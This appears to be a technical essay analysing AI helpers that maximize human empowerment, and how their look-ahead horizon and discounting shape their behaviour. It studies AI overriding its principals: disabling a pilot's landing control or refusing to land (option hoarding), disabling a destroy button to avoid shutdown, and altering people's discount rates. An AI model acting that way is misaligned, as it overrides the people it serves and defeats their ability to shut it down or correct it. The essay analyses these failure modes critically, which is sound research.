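A helper that looks one hour ahead has a strong reason to object to an eight-hour submarine dive, because the passenger can reach only the cabin in that time. If the helper looks a day ahead, the loss is small, since the passenger will be ashore again with most of the day left. The same was true of Franzmeyer's dead-end corridor. Zhao's submarine is therefore weaker evidence against long horizons than he suggests. But a helper that looks a day ahead would also see little harm in someone locking the passenger in the cabin for eight hours against their will.

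The protester tied to the tree also gets their options back later, but the protest depends on losing them for a while. If a helper stands by with a knife, ready to cut the rope, the loggers know that the protester can leave at any moment, and the protest loses some of its force. The helper counts being tied up as an extra option before the protest, but counts a loss once the person uses it. A longer look-ahead helps if the helper's model predicts that staying put will save the tree, because the person then gains influence over something that would otherwise be gone.

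Having a child belongs in all three rows because the couple loses some holiday options only until the child grows up, becoming a parent is permanent, and a family opens up new possibilities. Cannell names sexual attraction as the main human drive that departs from empowerment. He notes that children usually side with their parents and can help them live longer, but concedes that an AGI that empowered a narrowly defined group of people might try to end reproduction. He expects this tendency to weaken if the AGI empowers humanity in general.

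So his answer to the child case depends more on whose empowerment the helper counts than on how far ahead it looks. Counting only the parents' empowerment is also risky because, as Yang and colleagues found, assisting one person can disempower a bystander.

Changing the horizon cannot restore options that are permanently lost. In response to a related worry, Cannell says that a helper that truly sought to empower people would also give them power over itself, so they could presumably overrule it. The landing model suggests that this protection is weak. If the helper refuses to land and disables the landing control at n = 7, the pilot can still reach 15 of the 16 states, so empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3.91, a loss of 0.09 bits per step. Landing would remove all 4 bits.

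At n = 127, refusing to let the pilot land reduces empowerment by less than 0.006 bits, while landing reduces it by 8 bits. A longer look-ahead therefore makes the loss from refusing smaller and the loss from allowing the landing larger. The pilot's ability to land counts toward empowerment, but only as one option among many.

### How far Cannell's answers go

Cannell's best reply is that most apparent spending converts one form of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and the submarine passenger comes home with knowledge and a good story. Cannell accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. The reply is often correct, and it explains why a long horizon need not oppose education or travel. But the exchange maintains empowerment only if the person gains at least as many bits as they give up. In the savings example, the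 trip halves the number of things the person can buy, so it would have to double what they can do in some other way to make up for the loss.

He attributes the hovering of Du and colleagues' copilot on Lunar Lander to hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training. The copilot hovered when its weight on empowerment was too high. He also says the game is too short for convergence to apply. A real pilot has limited fuel, would die in a crash and could live for years after a safe landing, so a helper with a long horizon would land.

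The fuel argument works if the pilot has more options on the ground than in the air. Suppose a hovering pilot has 4 bits of empowerment and fuel for 100 more steps. If landing would raise that to 6 bits, the helper lands immediately. If landing would lower it to 3, a patient helper hovers until the last safe moment and then lands, even if the pilot wanted to land at the start. Cannell's example is also a different kind of case, because his pilot trades options in the air for options on the ground, while the craft in the game permanently loses its options.

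Zhao denies that hovering is just a hyperparameter problem. He argues that if human empowerment were safe to maximize, giving it more weight should not make the copilot override the pilot. Cannell is right that a suitable weight existed, but the researchers could recognize it only because they knew the pilots wanted to land. Tuning can fix a helper for a known task, but Cannell's argument isn't about that case.

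For ordinary spending, Cannell suggests setting the helper's discount rate to match the person's, but warns that taking this too far breaks the convergence. People may not have a single rate to match. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. No constant γ produces both choices, because the two payments are one day apart in each case.

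Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, can produce this reversal. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, simulated an agent that could take 4 points at any time or work for six steps to earn 1,000. At one hyperbolic setting, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points now and start the long task next. It never started, and earned 792 points over 200 steps instead of the 33,000 available. The researchers recorded no such changes of plan with constant discounts. A helper that copied a person's discounting exactly could copy this procrastination too.

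Using learned values for the short term is more promising, but it requires the goal inference that empowerment was meant to replace. It also requires a boundary between short and long term. Someone who saves for ten years to buy a house is following a long-term plan, but spends the money in a single afternoon. If the learned values cover only that afternoon, they must outweigh decades of lost options, as B had to in the savings example.

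A helper could also close the gap by changing the person. Cannell expects that an AGI would eventually try to alter some aspects of people's minds, and thinks the changes would probably be in their long-term interest. He sees no incentive for it to change their long-term goals, but grants that it might want to change their discount rate to match its own. A person who no longer wanted to spend would not object to a helper that never let them, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the helper's horizon was right.

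Cannell and Zhao disagree most sharply about a person who wants to die. Death ends empowerment at every horizon, so they largely agree that the helper would prevent suicide, but they dispute whether that would be right. Cannell thinks a well-aligned AI would do so anyway, and he counts the case in favour of his proposal. Zhao fears that the helper could trap someone in worsening misery.

Zhao also sketches a possible remedy: a helper with one mode that empowers the person, another that infers the person's goal and assists with it, and a higher-level module that detects when the person intends to commit. He doubts that this would work well, because the module would have to distinguish a pilot who is coming in to land from one who is losing control, when both are descending and running out of options.

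## An objective built on people's ability to reach many possible goals

Zhao sketches a remedy that keeps empowerment as the measure and adds a module that decides when to stop maximizing it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment, which counts the states a person could reach, with a measure that counts the goals a person could attain. Their AI uses a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each one, and it never estimates which goal the person actually has.

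### From one goal to long-term power

Heitzig and Potham reworked the formulas in 2026. The new version starts with a single goal g, which is a set of states that would satisfy the person. Attainment of that goal from state s is:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and γₕ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

E is the average over possible next states s′, given how the person pursues g and how the AI behaves. A goal still unmet when the modelled world ends scores 0. C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, multiplied by γₕ for each step it takes. At γₕ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.90.

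The person's power, in bits, combines all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which favours goals that people can reach reliably. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, two certain goals add up to 2, while four goals that each have a 50% chance add up to only 1.

The third formula combines people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s))

The sum runs over everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. At ξ = 1, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to another person who starts with 1 bit. If there is only one person, P equals I.

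The last formula combines moments in time:

L(s₀) = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP(s₀)) + γᵣ2^(−ηP(s₁)) + γᵣ²2^(−ηP(s₂)) + …)^ρ]

Each moment adds a penalty, and the AI tries to keep the discounted total low. At η = 1, the penalty is 1 when the person has 0 bits of power, 0.5 at 1 bit and 0.25 at 2 bits. The exponent ρ sets how strongly the AI avoids uncertainty. The calculations below set ξ, η and ρ to 1 unless otherwise noted.

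The AI maximizes L only softly, so it chooses better actions more often but not always. This softness is a precaution in case the measure leaves out something important about power. With the setting used in the 2025 experiment, an action with half the expected penalty is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

### Two discounts and a preference for steady power

γₕ does the work of a look-ahead horizon, although it fades gradually and has no cutoff. γᵣ is the planning discount. Both must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the reasons differ in strength.

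For γₕ, Heitzig and Potham require an unattained goal to score less than 1, because goals can become irrelevant over time. Delay must therefore count, but many formulas would meet this requirement, and they describe a constant discount as a pragmatic choice of the simplest one. For γᵣ, they require that adding the same first moment to two possible futures never changes which is better, and that having more power sooner is better than having it later. Together with their other conditions, these requirements imply a constant discount, which avoids the daily rescheduling that kept the saver from ever taking the trip. Neither argument determines the value of γₕ or γᵣ.

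An equal delay to every goal must also not change how the AI ranks situations, so γₕ matters only when some goals are further away than others. Suppose the AI can make either 4 goals reachable in one step or 16 goals reachable in 50 steps. At ζ = 2, the 16 distant goals give the person more power only if γₕ is above about 0.986. The exponent ζ also shortens the effective horizon, because it applies to the discount as well as the probability. At γₕ = 0.99, an orchard that takes 200 steps counts as 0.13 of a goal before squaring and 0.02 after. At γₕ = 0.999, it counts as 0.67 after squaring.

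Although the parameter η does not set a time scale, it affects how the AI treats long projects by making it prefer steady power to a mixture of high and low. In the earlier bridge example, a helper that added up bits would build at any γ above 0.913. If the person's power fell and rose in the same way, this AI would build only above 0.954, because it gives more weight to the loss during construction than to the later gain. With γᵣ = 0.95, it would refuse a bridge that the earlier helper would build. Its aversion to temporary losses would make its help myopic.

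One variant adds up each person's power over time before combining the totals across people. It has a separate discount for each person's future, which the designer could base on life expectancy. This is the closest the proposal comes to giving each person their own time horizon, but life expectancy is a poor guide to how far ahead someone is planning, which could be hours for a dinner or years for a degree.

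### Deadlines and other goals that take time

The 2026 version requires every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so that a person's power is never negative. Otherwise, the designer chooses the goals, possibly using a language model's general knowledge of what people want. The 2025 version also required that a person could not go from one state that satisfies a goal to another that satisfies the same goal. The goal of being at the station at exactly five o'clock meets this requirement, so goals could have fixed times even in that version.

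Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the measure to goals about a whole sequence of events, such as eating an apple after finishing a coffee. They score each goal from the first moment at which events guarantee it. The goal of never entering a room is met only when the period ends, so at γₕ = 0.99 it scores 0.37 over 100 steps, even if the person is certain to stay out. A longer period lowers the score further. Setting γₕ to 1 removes this penalty. They allow this because their period is finite, but the designer then has to choose its length.

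The list can also distort the result. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may appear in many more variations than others, and suggest avoiding the choice of a list by treating every possible state as a goal. But then a longer horizon can make a powerless person look more powerful. Suppose a person can do nothing while the world passes through a long, fixed series of new states. Each future state counts as a goal the person will attain, so with ζ = 2 their power approaches 2.4 bits at γₕ = 0.9 and 5.7 bits at γₕ = 0.99.

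Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective could game the choice of its own goals. They do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

### The locked-door experiment

The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in a small gridworld where a simulated person was separated from a goal square by a locked door they could not open. The AI did not know which square the person wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would walk to each square, then learned its own behaviour from the power measure. The person's goal had a 1% chance of changing at each step.

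In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Moving aside matters because C depends on what the AI itself does, and the person can't get through the open door if the AI is standing in it.

The experiment set both discounts to 0.99 and tried no other values, so it doesn't show how the horizon affects the AI. It also included no rival method, so it doesn't show whether counting goals works better than counting states. Opening a door only adds options, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI would let a person take a step that removes some. The 2026 version has no experiments and leaves them to a later paper.

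### Asking again before obeying

The other evidence comes from small models that Heitzig and Potham solve by calculation. In one, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI first commits to a number k, and acts only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row, as an order followed by k − 1 confirmations. If the answers conflict, the person and the AI start again.

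More confirmations reduce mistakes but take longer. The AI in this model cares only about the person's present power (γᵣ = 0), so it chooses the k that gives the person's goal the highest score. The table applies their 2026 formula at four values of γₕ:

| γₕ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.768 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.941 | 2 |
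| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 4 |

At the short horizon, γₕ = 0.9, the AI obeys the first order and accepts a 10% risk of doing the wrong thing. At 0.999, it asks for two confirmations. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about one more, so a long γₕ delays the person only slightly. (The 2025 version gives k = 3 at γₕ = 0.99, because it discounts the steps differently.)

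Heitzig and Potham add that a positive γᵣ would increase the number of confirmations, since delay lets the person keep the choice for longer. They don't calculate this effect, and it depends on what the model includes after the AI acts. While the choice between A and B is open, the person has about 1 bit of power, and the penalty is 0.5 per step. Afterwards, the person has 0 bits and the penalty is 1 per step.

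A designer who cuts the model short can reverse the AI's preference between acting now and waiting. Consider a patient AI, with γᵣ = 0.99. If the modelled world ends as soon as the AI acts, acting now adds a penalty of 1 and waiting one more step adds 0.5 + 0.99, or 1.49, so the AI would act now. If the finished state continues forever, acting now adds 100 and waiting adds 99.5, so the AI would wait. The preference reverses because the formula gives no penalty after the model ends, as if everyone were all-powerful from then on.

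### What happens to power when a goal is reached

The 2025 equations include only future arrivals, so a goal drops out of the sum once the person attains it. The 2026 version corrects this by giving the goal a full score of 1 for as long as the person's state satisfies it. For example, the sum does not fall when someone arrives at a café and can easily walk back.

This can also remove the objection to spending. In the earlier example, a person with $16,000 wants an $8,000 trip. Suppose the list of goals contains having made the trip and owning each of 16 things that cost $1,000. Before the trip, the person could attain any one of these 17 goals. Afterwards, the trip counts in full, and the person can still afford any one of the other 16 with the remaining $8,000. The person's power rises slightly because an attained goal has no delay to discount, so the AI has no reason to postpone the trip.

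The result depends on how the designer describes the goals. If each goal were a complete shopping list drawn from the 16 things, the number of affordable lists would fall from 65,536 to 39,203, a loss of 0.74 bits. The AI's model must also record that the trip took place, or the goal would no longer count once the person got home.

Final steps that rule out most other goals are a harder case. One example in the 2025 paper is a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. A person who is awake can attain about 100 goals, and having the pill adds slightly to that total. A person in a coma can attain only one goal, staying alive. If having the pill adds half a goal, an AI with a short horizon (γᵣ = 0.5) provides it only when the chance that the person takes it is below about 1 in 20,000 per step. At γᵣ = 0.99, the limit is about 1 in 2 million.

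Most people would approve of that caution, but the calculation uses only the number of goals before and after, so it applies equally to landing an aircraft. Suppose a pilot can land at any of 16 places, each of which is a separate goal, and can never take off again. The AI can disable the landing control. The table shows the highest chance of landing per step at which the AI would leave the control on, ignoring the small discount on goals one step away:

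| Goals attainable in the air | γᵣ = 0.5 | γᵣ = 0.9 | γᵣ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | Any |
| 2 | 89% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

In the first row, staying in the air is the only goal the pilot could attain without landing. Disabling the control would leave the pilot with one goal, the same number as landing would, so the AI gains nothing by disabling it. This improves on counting reachable states, where a helper could block the landing and lose little. But with one more goal in the air, an AI at γᵣ = 0.99 disables the control for any pilot likely to land within about 100 steps. Counting goals therefore reduces option hoarding in some cases but doesn't remove it, and a longer planning horizon makes the hoarding worse.

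Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey orders eventually, because otherwise the person could not attain the goals that depend on its obedience. But in their confirmation model, the AI obeys because it committed to a value of k before the person gave the order. Without that commitment, the AI chooses its action by comparing the states that could follow. When the pilot asks to land, landing leaves the pilot with one attainable goal. Waiting leaves more, as long as the AI might obey later, so it scores higher. The comparison is the same at the next step, though an AI that maximizes softly would still land some of the time.

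They also prove that, with one rational person and an AI that maximizes fully, the AI does best to make binding commitments where it can. But it commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, so its commitments make it more predictable without making it more likely to land.

The same reasoning applies to switching off the AI. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. Suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and pauses it 1% of the time. The AI then leaves the destroy button working if the chance that the person presses it is below roughly 1% per step at γᵣ = 0.9, or roughly 0.1% at γᵣ = 0.99. To keep people from depending on the AI too much, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume that, at each step, it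 could stop working with a probability greater than 1 − γᵣ.

They have proved results for the confirmation, commitment and button models under simplifying assumptions. Other predictions, such as that the AI would follow social norms and share resources fairly, appear in the 2026 version as hypotheses without formal analysis. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people.

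They also suggest a compromise with goal inference, in which the AI starts with equal weights on all goals and updates them as it learns about the person. In the landing example with two goals in the air, each of the 18 goals starts with a weight of 1/18, so the pilot loses about 4.2 bits by landing. If the AI becomes 90% confident that the pilot wants a particular runway, the pilot loses only 0.15 bits by landing there. The loss is then small at any horizon, but the AI needs evidence of what the pilot wants.

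## Working out a person's horizon from what they do

A helper might also estimate how far ahead a person plans by watching what they do. This is hard because the same behaviour often fits both a patient person and an impatient one.

Suppose a helper watches someone give up 1 unit now for a reward R that arrives ten steps later. A person who discounts each step by γ values that reward at γ¹⁰R, so they accept if γ¹⁰R > 1. If R = 2, the choice fits any γ above 0.933, which corresponds to looking at least about 15 steps ahead. If R = 10, it fits any γ above 0.794, or at least about 5 steps. The helper can't see how much the reward matters to the person, so it can't tell which limit applies.

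Another choice narrows the range of possible γ. Suppose the person also refuses to give up 1 unit for the same reward 30 steps later. Then γ lies between 0.933 and 0.977 if R = 2, and between 0.794 and 0.926 if R = 10. These ranges don't overlap, so the helper still needs to know R to estimate γ.

### Why more observations don't help

Economists study this problem with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a few options, each choice affects the situations they face later, and random influences make the choices slightly unpredictable. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit the main negative result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Even an observer who knew the exact probability of every choice in every situation could not work out the discount factor, because for any value from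 0 up to but not including 1, some set of preferences reproduces the choices perfectly.

In the standard model, the log-odds of picking one option over another equal the difference between their total values. An option's total value is its immediate value plus γ times the expected value of what follows. An observer can therefore fit the same choices with any γ by calculating the later part, subtracting it, and treating the remainder as the immediate value.

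For example, suppose a student is equally likely to study or rest each evening. Resting has an immediate value of 0, and studying makes the next day worth 2 units more. Since the student chooses both equally often, they must have the same total value, so the immediate value of studying must be −2γ, where γ is the discount factor. A student with γ = 0.9 who finds studying quite unpleasant (−1.8) therefore behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.1 who hardly minds it (−0.2). Watching for another year would not help the helper tell them apart, and it could not detect a wrong γ from a poor fit, because every γ fits equally well. Abbring and Daljord report that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95.

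### Comparisons that reveal patience

To recover the discount, the observer needs an extra assumption. Abbring and Daljord analyse exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that two situations offer the same thing now but different things later. Suppose that before an exam, studying is as unpleasant as usual but makes the next day worth 3 units more instead of 2. The unpleasantness cancels out, so the log-odds of studying rise by γ. If the student now studies 62% of the time, γ is about 0.5, and at 71% it is about 0.9. But if the student dreads studying before an exam more than on other evenings, the rise is smaller and the helper underestimates γ.

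Real examples come from prices that change at a threshold. Under one American drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25% of their costs while the year's total was between $275 and $2,510, then all of the costs up to $5,726. A patient who thinks ahead cuts back before reaching $2,510, while a short-sighted one waits until after.

In longer problems, the value of the future depends on γ, so the equation can have several solutions. In a three-state example, Abbring and Daljord find that discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the restriction and reproduce the choices. Someone with the lower value barely looks beyond the next step, while someone with the higher value looks about 20 steps ahead.

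The equation for γ can have a unique solution when one of the actions makes the past irrelevant to what follows. For example, a manager who replaces a bus engine resets its mileage to zero, so what follows is the same however worn the old engine was, and the equation becomes linear in γ. The same is true of an action that ends the problem altogether, as many steps that close off options do. The steps that an option-hoarding helper delays or prevents are therefore some of its best evidence about the person's horizon. However, the helper would need to see many of them, and few people repeat steps as large as spending their life savings.

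A known final period also helps, because the person then has no later period to consider and their choices reveal only immediate preferences. Comparing these choices with those made one period earlier shows how much the person discounts the future, provided that their preferences stay the same. A helper using this method would have to watch until the deadline, so it would learn the discount too late for the current project.

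### When the assumed discount is slightly wrong

Goal inference often relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), many of these algorithms treat the person's discount as known.

A helper that assumes the wrong discount factor will also misjudge what the person wants. Suppose someone with γ = 0.95 gives up 1 unit for a reward of 2 ten steps later, and the helper knows the size of the reward but assumes γ = 0.9. It calculates that the reward is worth only 0.70 now, so it concludes that the person must have got at least 0.30 units of enjoyment from the sacrifice itself. If the sacrifice was saving money, the helper believes the person likes saving for its own sake, which gives it another reason to discourage spending.

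*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that nearly all standard models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the error can be. They score the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount differs even slightly from the true one, the standard models can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

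The result depends on a transformation called potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For someone who discounts by γ, these additions cancel along every route except for a fixed amount at the start, so behaviour stays the same. A helper that assumes γ = 0.94 therefore can't distinguish rewards that differ by 0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the person's true discount is 0.95, −0.01Φ(s′) is left over on each move. Φ can be arbitrarily large, and a state with Φ = 1,000 produces an error of 10 units per visit.

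This is the worst case, and typical errors could be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains among them. They also note that misjudging how consistently the person chooses well does not cause this problem, so it is more important to estimate the discount carefully.

Watching several people can narrow down the possible horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a goal but plan over different horizons, as doctors may do when they decide how quickly to take patients off a ventilator. In its tests with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour. The shared goal acts as an exclusion restriction. A personal helper can't count on this, because the person's neighbours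 probably have different goals.

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning the reward and the discount together, but chooses the discount that best reproduces the expert's behaviour. With little data, a shorter horizon gives better predictions in unfamiliar situations. A helper that also used the chosen discount to set its own horizon could underestimate how far ahead the person plans, making its help short-sighted.

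### People who change their plans

All of this assumes a constant discount. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead models people as hyperbolic discounters, who weight a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). In its simulations, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. She is naive, meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

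The researchers' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting and calculates how likely each one is given the person's actions. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a version that did not allow for inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Human judges reasoned similarly to the program. When 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, they gave temptation the highest ratings.

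A probability of 0.59 gives the helper little basis for acting, and Evans and colleagues stress that a few actions often fail to single out one set of preferences. Beth, for example, might be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know has closed. Even if the helper were certain of its answer, it would still have to choose a horizon, because Alice's plan and her behaviour imply different ones. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an adviser with a duty to act in someone's interest might properly correct such inconsistencies, but the adviser must first decide which of the two horizons is the mistake.

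In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) use a simpler form of inconsistency. A reward t steps away has the weight bδᵗ, where b measures the bias towards the present and δ is an ordinary discount factor. They show that the negative result still holds, because any b and δ can fit the choices for some set of preferences. Exclusion restrictions usually recover both numbers in principle, but in realistic samples they give a precise estimate only of the product bδ.

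This can leave the long-term horizon very uncertain. Someone with b = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 and someone with b = 0.95 and δ = 0.5 both have a product of 0.475, so they weigh a reward now against one at the next step in the same way. But a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.30 for the first person and about 0.001 for the second.

Abbring and colleagues think people's willingness to restrict their own future choices may be better evidence. Someone who locks up their savings for no immediate benefit probably expects to be tempted later. An empowerment-maximizing helper would count the lock as a loss of options and might talk the person out of it. It could make a similar mistake with Beth by clearing a shortcut past the doughnut shop.

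### Four levels of knowledge

Even if the helper knew a person's discount exactly, it would not know how long their plan is, since a very patient person may only be cooking dinner. The table compares four levels of knowledge the helper could have, using the examples of the bridge, the landing and the savings. At the first three levels, the helper maximizes the person's empowerment and gets no separate reward for landing or for the trip.

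| What the helper knows | Building a bridge | Landing a craft | Spending savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Depends on γ | Keeps hovering | Keeps saving |
| A stated deadline | Builds if there is time to benefit | Hovers until the deadline | Saves until the deadline |
| Which steps are final | Depends on γ | Lets the pilot land | Lets the person spend |
| The full goal | Builds if the goal needs it | Helps reach the right site | Helps buy the right thing |

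A deadline is most useful in the bridge example. A helper that adds up bits of empowerment until the person leaves will build the bridge only if the stay is longer than 18 steps, whatever γ its designer might have chosen. It can still waste effort building for someone who only wants to fish from the near bank.

For landing and spending, a helper can learn from a deadline how long the plan takes, but not which options the person is willing to give up. Suppose two people each have $16,000 and a deadline of 31 December. One needs all of it that day for a house deposit, and the other wants to spend it on travel before then. A helper that protects the money until the deadline does what the house buyer needs but prevents the traveller's trip.

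Knowing which steps are final can make the choice of horizon irrelevant. Suppose a pilot lists landing as a final step, and the helper scores the landed craft as if the pilot still had the options available just before touchdown. In the earlier landing model, landing then does not lower the helper's score at any n or γ. The helper still tries to prevent a crash, because crashing is not on the list. This rule allows the pilot to land but does not specify when, so the pilot must trigger the landing. If the helper could trigger it, landing too early would not lower its score. The helper may also resist landing slightly if the pilot's options are about to increase.

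The kind of information matters more than the amount. A yes-or-no answer about whether landing is acceptable lets the craft land, even though it carries at most 1 bit, while a date picked from 64 equally likely ones carries 6 bits and leaves the craft in the air.

The list is harder to write for savings. If it includes all spending, the helper won't intervene when a fraudster persuades the person to hand over the money. If it includes only one particular $8,000 trip, the person has practically stated the goal. A list such as "travel and education" would rule out much of the harm and still leave the person's choice open.

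A helper that knows the deadline and has a list of final steps can handle all three examples fairly well without knowing the full goal. It can judge whether the bridge will prove worthwhile before the deadline, and it doesn't obstruct the landing or the trip, though it still can't choose a runway. None of the experiments described so far gave a helper this combination, so how well it would work with real people is unknown.

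### Asking, and a cutoff that follows the answer

The simplest way to get a deadline or a list is to ask, and a rough answer is enough. In the bridge example, the helper only needs to know whether the person is likely to stay well over 18 steps. Building gains 14 bits in total if they stay 25 steps and loses 6 if they stay 15. If both are equally likely, building gains 4 bits on average, so the helper should build.

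Asking someone about the same reward at different delays can also reveal their patience. Suppose they would give up at most 1.2 units for a reward ten steps away and at most 0.72 for the same reward 20 steps away. The ratio, 0.6, equals γ¹⁰, so γ is about 0.95 and the reward is worth 2. Two answers are enough to determine both values, which any number of observed choices might fail to do. However, Alice would probably answer with the patience she had when she planned to eat at the café. An offer to lock up her savings until a chosen date might work better, since accepting it has consequences.

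Once the helper has a deadline, it can set n to the number of steps remaining. This is one version of the changing cutoff that Zhao thought would be hard to build. In the earlier landing example, hovering for one more step reduces the 50-point landing reward by 1%, or 0.5 points, but gains the helper 0.1 × log₂(2n + 2) points. With 127 steps left, the gain is 0.8 points, so the helper hovers. The gain falls to 0.5 points when 15 steps remain, and after that the helper lands.

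The same helper would never land if n were fixed at 31, so the shrinking cutoff is an improvement. But a pilot who wanted to land immediately would still have to wait about 112 steps. The method also needs the landing reward, which already defines landing as desirable.

### Switching between empowerment and goal inference

Du and colleagues suggested combining goal inference with empowerment, and their block experiment gives a rough idea of how confident a helper should be before it switches between them. When the person started in the centre, goal inference with a short, correct list of goals saved about 2.2 steps compared with empowerment.

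If a wrong guess always traps the person until the trial ends after 1,000 steps, switching to goal inference helps only when the guess is right more than 99.7% of the time. If the helper notices the problem and returns to empowerment after ten wasted steps, the threshold drops to about 82%, so being able to switch back matters more than a slightly better guess.

The helper may be unable to undo a step that closes off other options. If it lands at the wrong site or spends the savings on the wrong thing, noticing ten steps later is no use. It should demand much more confidence before such a step, but this is also where it has the least evidence about the person's goal. A person on a grid reveals their goal within a few moves, whereas someone who has saved for nine years has revealed only that they save, which is consistent with many goals and discount rates.

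### Goal-directed empowerment

The methods can also run at the same time. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, describe an agent that keeps its options open while pursuing a goal of its own. It maximizes h-step empowerment, where h is the look-ahead horizon, but considers only those mixtures of action sequences that are good enough for the goal:

average Q ≥ Q̄

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows a sequence and then takes the best route to the goal, and Q̄ is the minimum it will accept. The method still requires knowing the goal, because Q depends on it. In the experiments, the researchers set a weight μ instead of Q̄. At μ = 0 the agent considers only empowerment, and at high values it takes the best route to the goal.

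An agent that knows exactly where its goal is can still hoard options and stop short of it. In one grid, the shortest way to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, and the agent lost 1 point for every step. With h = 4 and μ = 0.03, it stopped at the tunnel entrance. At μ = 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at μ = 0.17 it reached the goal from every starting point. Moving one step nearer to the goal improves Q by about 1, which adds only about μ to the score. When μ is low, this gain doesn't make up for the options the agent loses in the tunnel.

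Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that some of this caution is useful because goals change. In another grid, an agent with h = 3 and μ = 0.03 took a longer route around a tunnel, while an agent that pursued only the goal went through it. After five to eight steps, the researchers moved the goal to a random place. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did at least as well as the other, and perhaps slightly better. In a grid with two goals, the cautious agent stayed on a path that led to both until it had to choose. A helper could usefully keep both goals within reach for a person who hasn't decided between them.

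These agents act for themselves, and the paper reports no comparison of horizons. For a helper, the minimum Q̄ could represent a deadline. Since each step subtracts 1 point, requiring an average Q of at least −20 means the person should expect to reach the goal within about 20 steps. The helper would have to lower this limit by one at every step, because otherwise the person could stay 20 steps from the goal forever.
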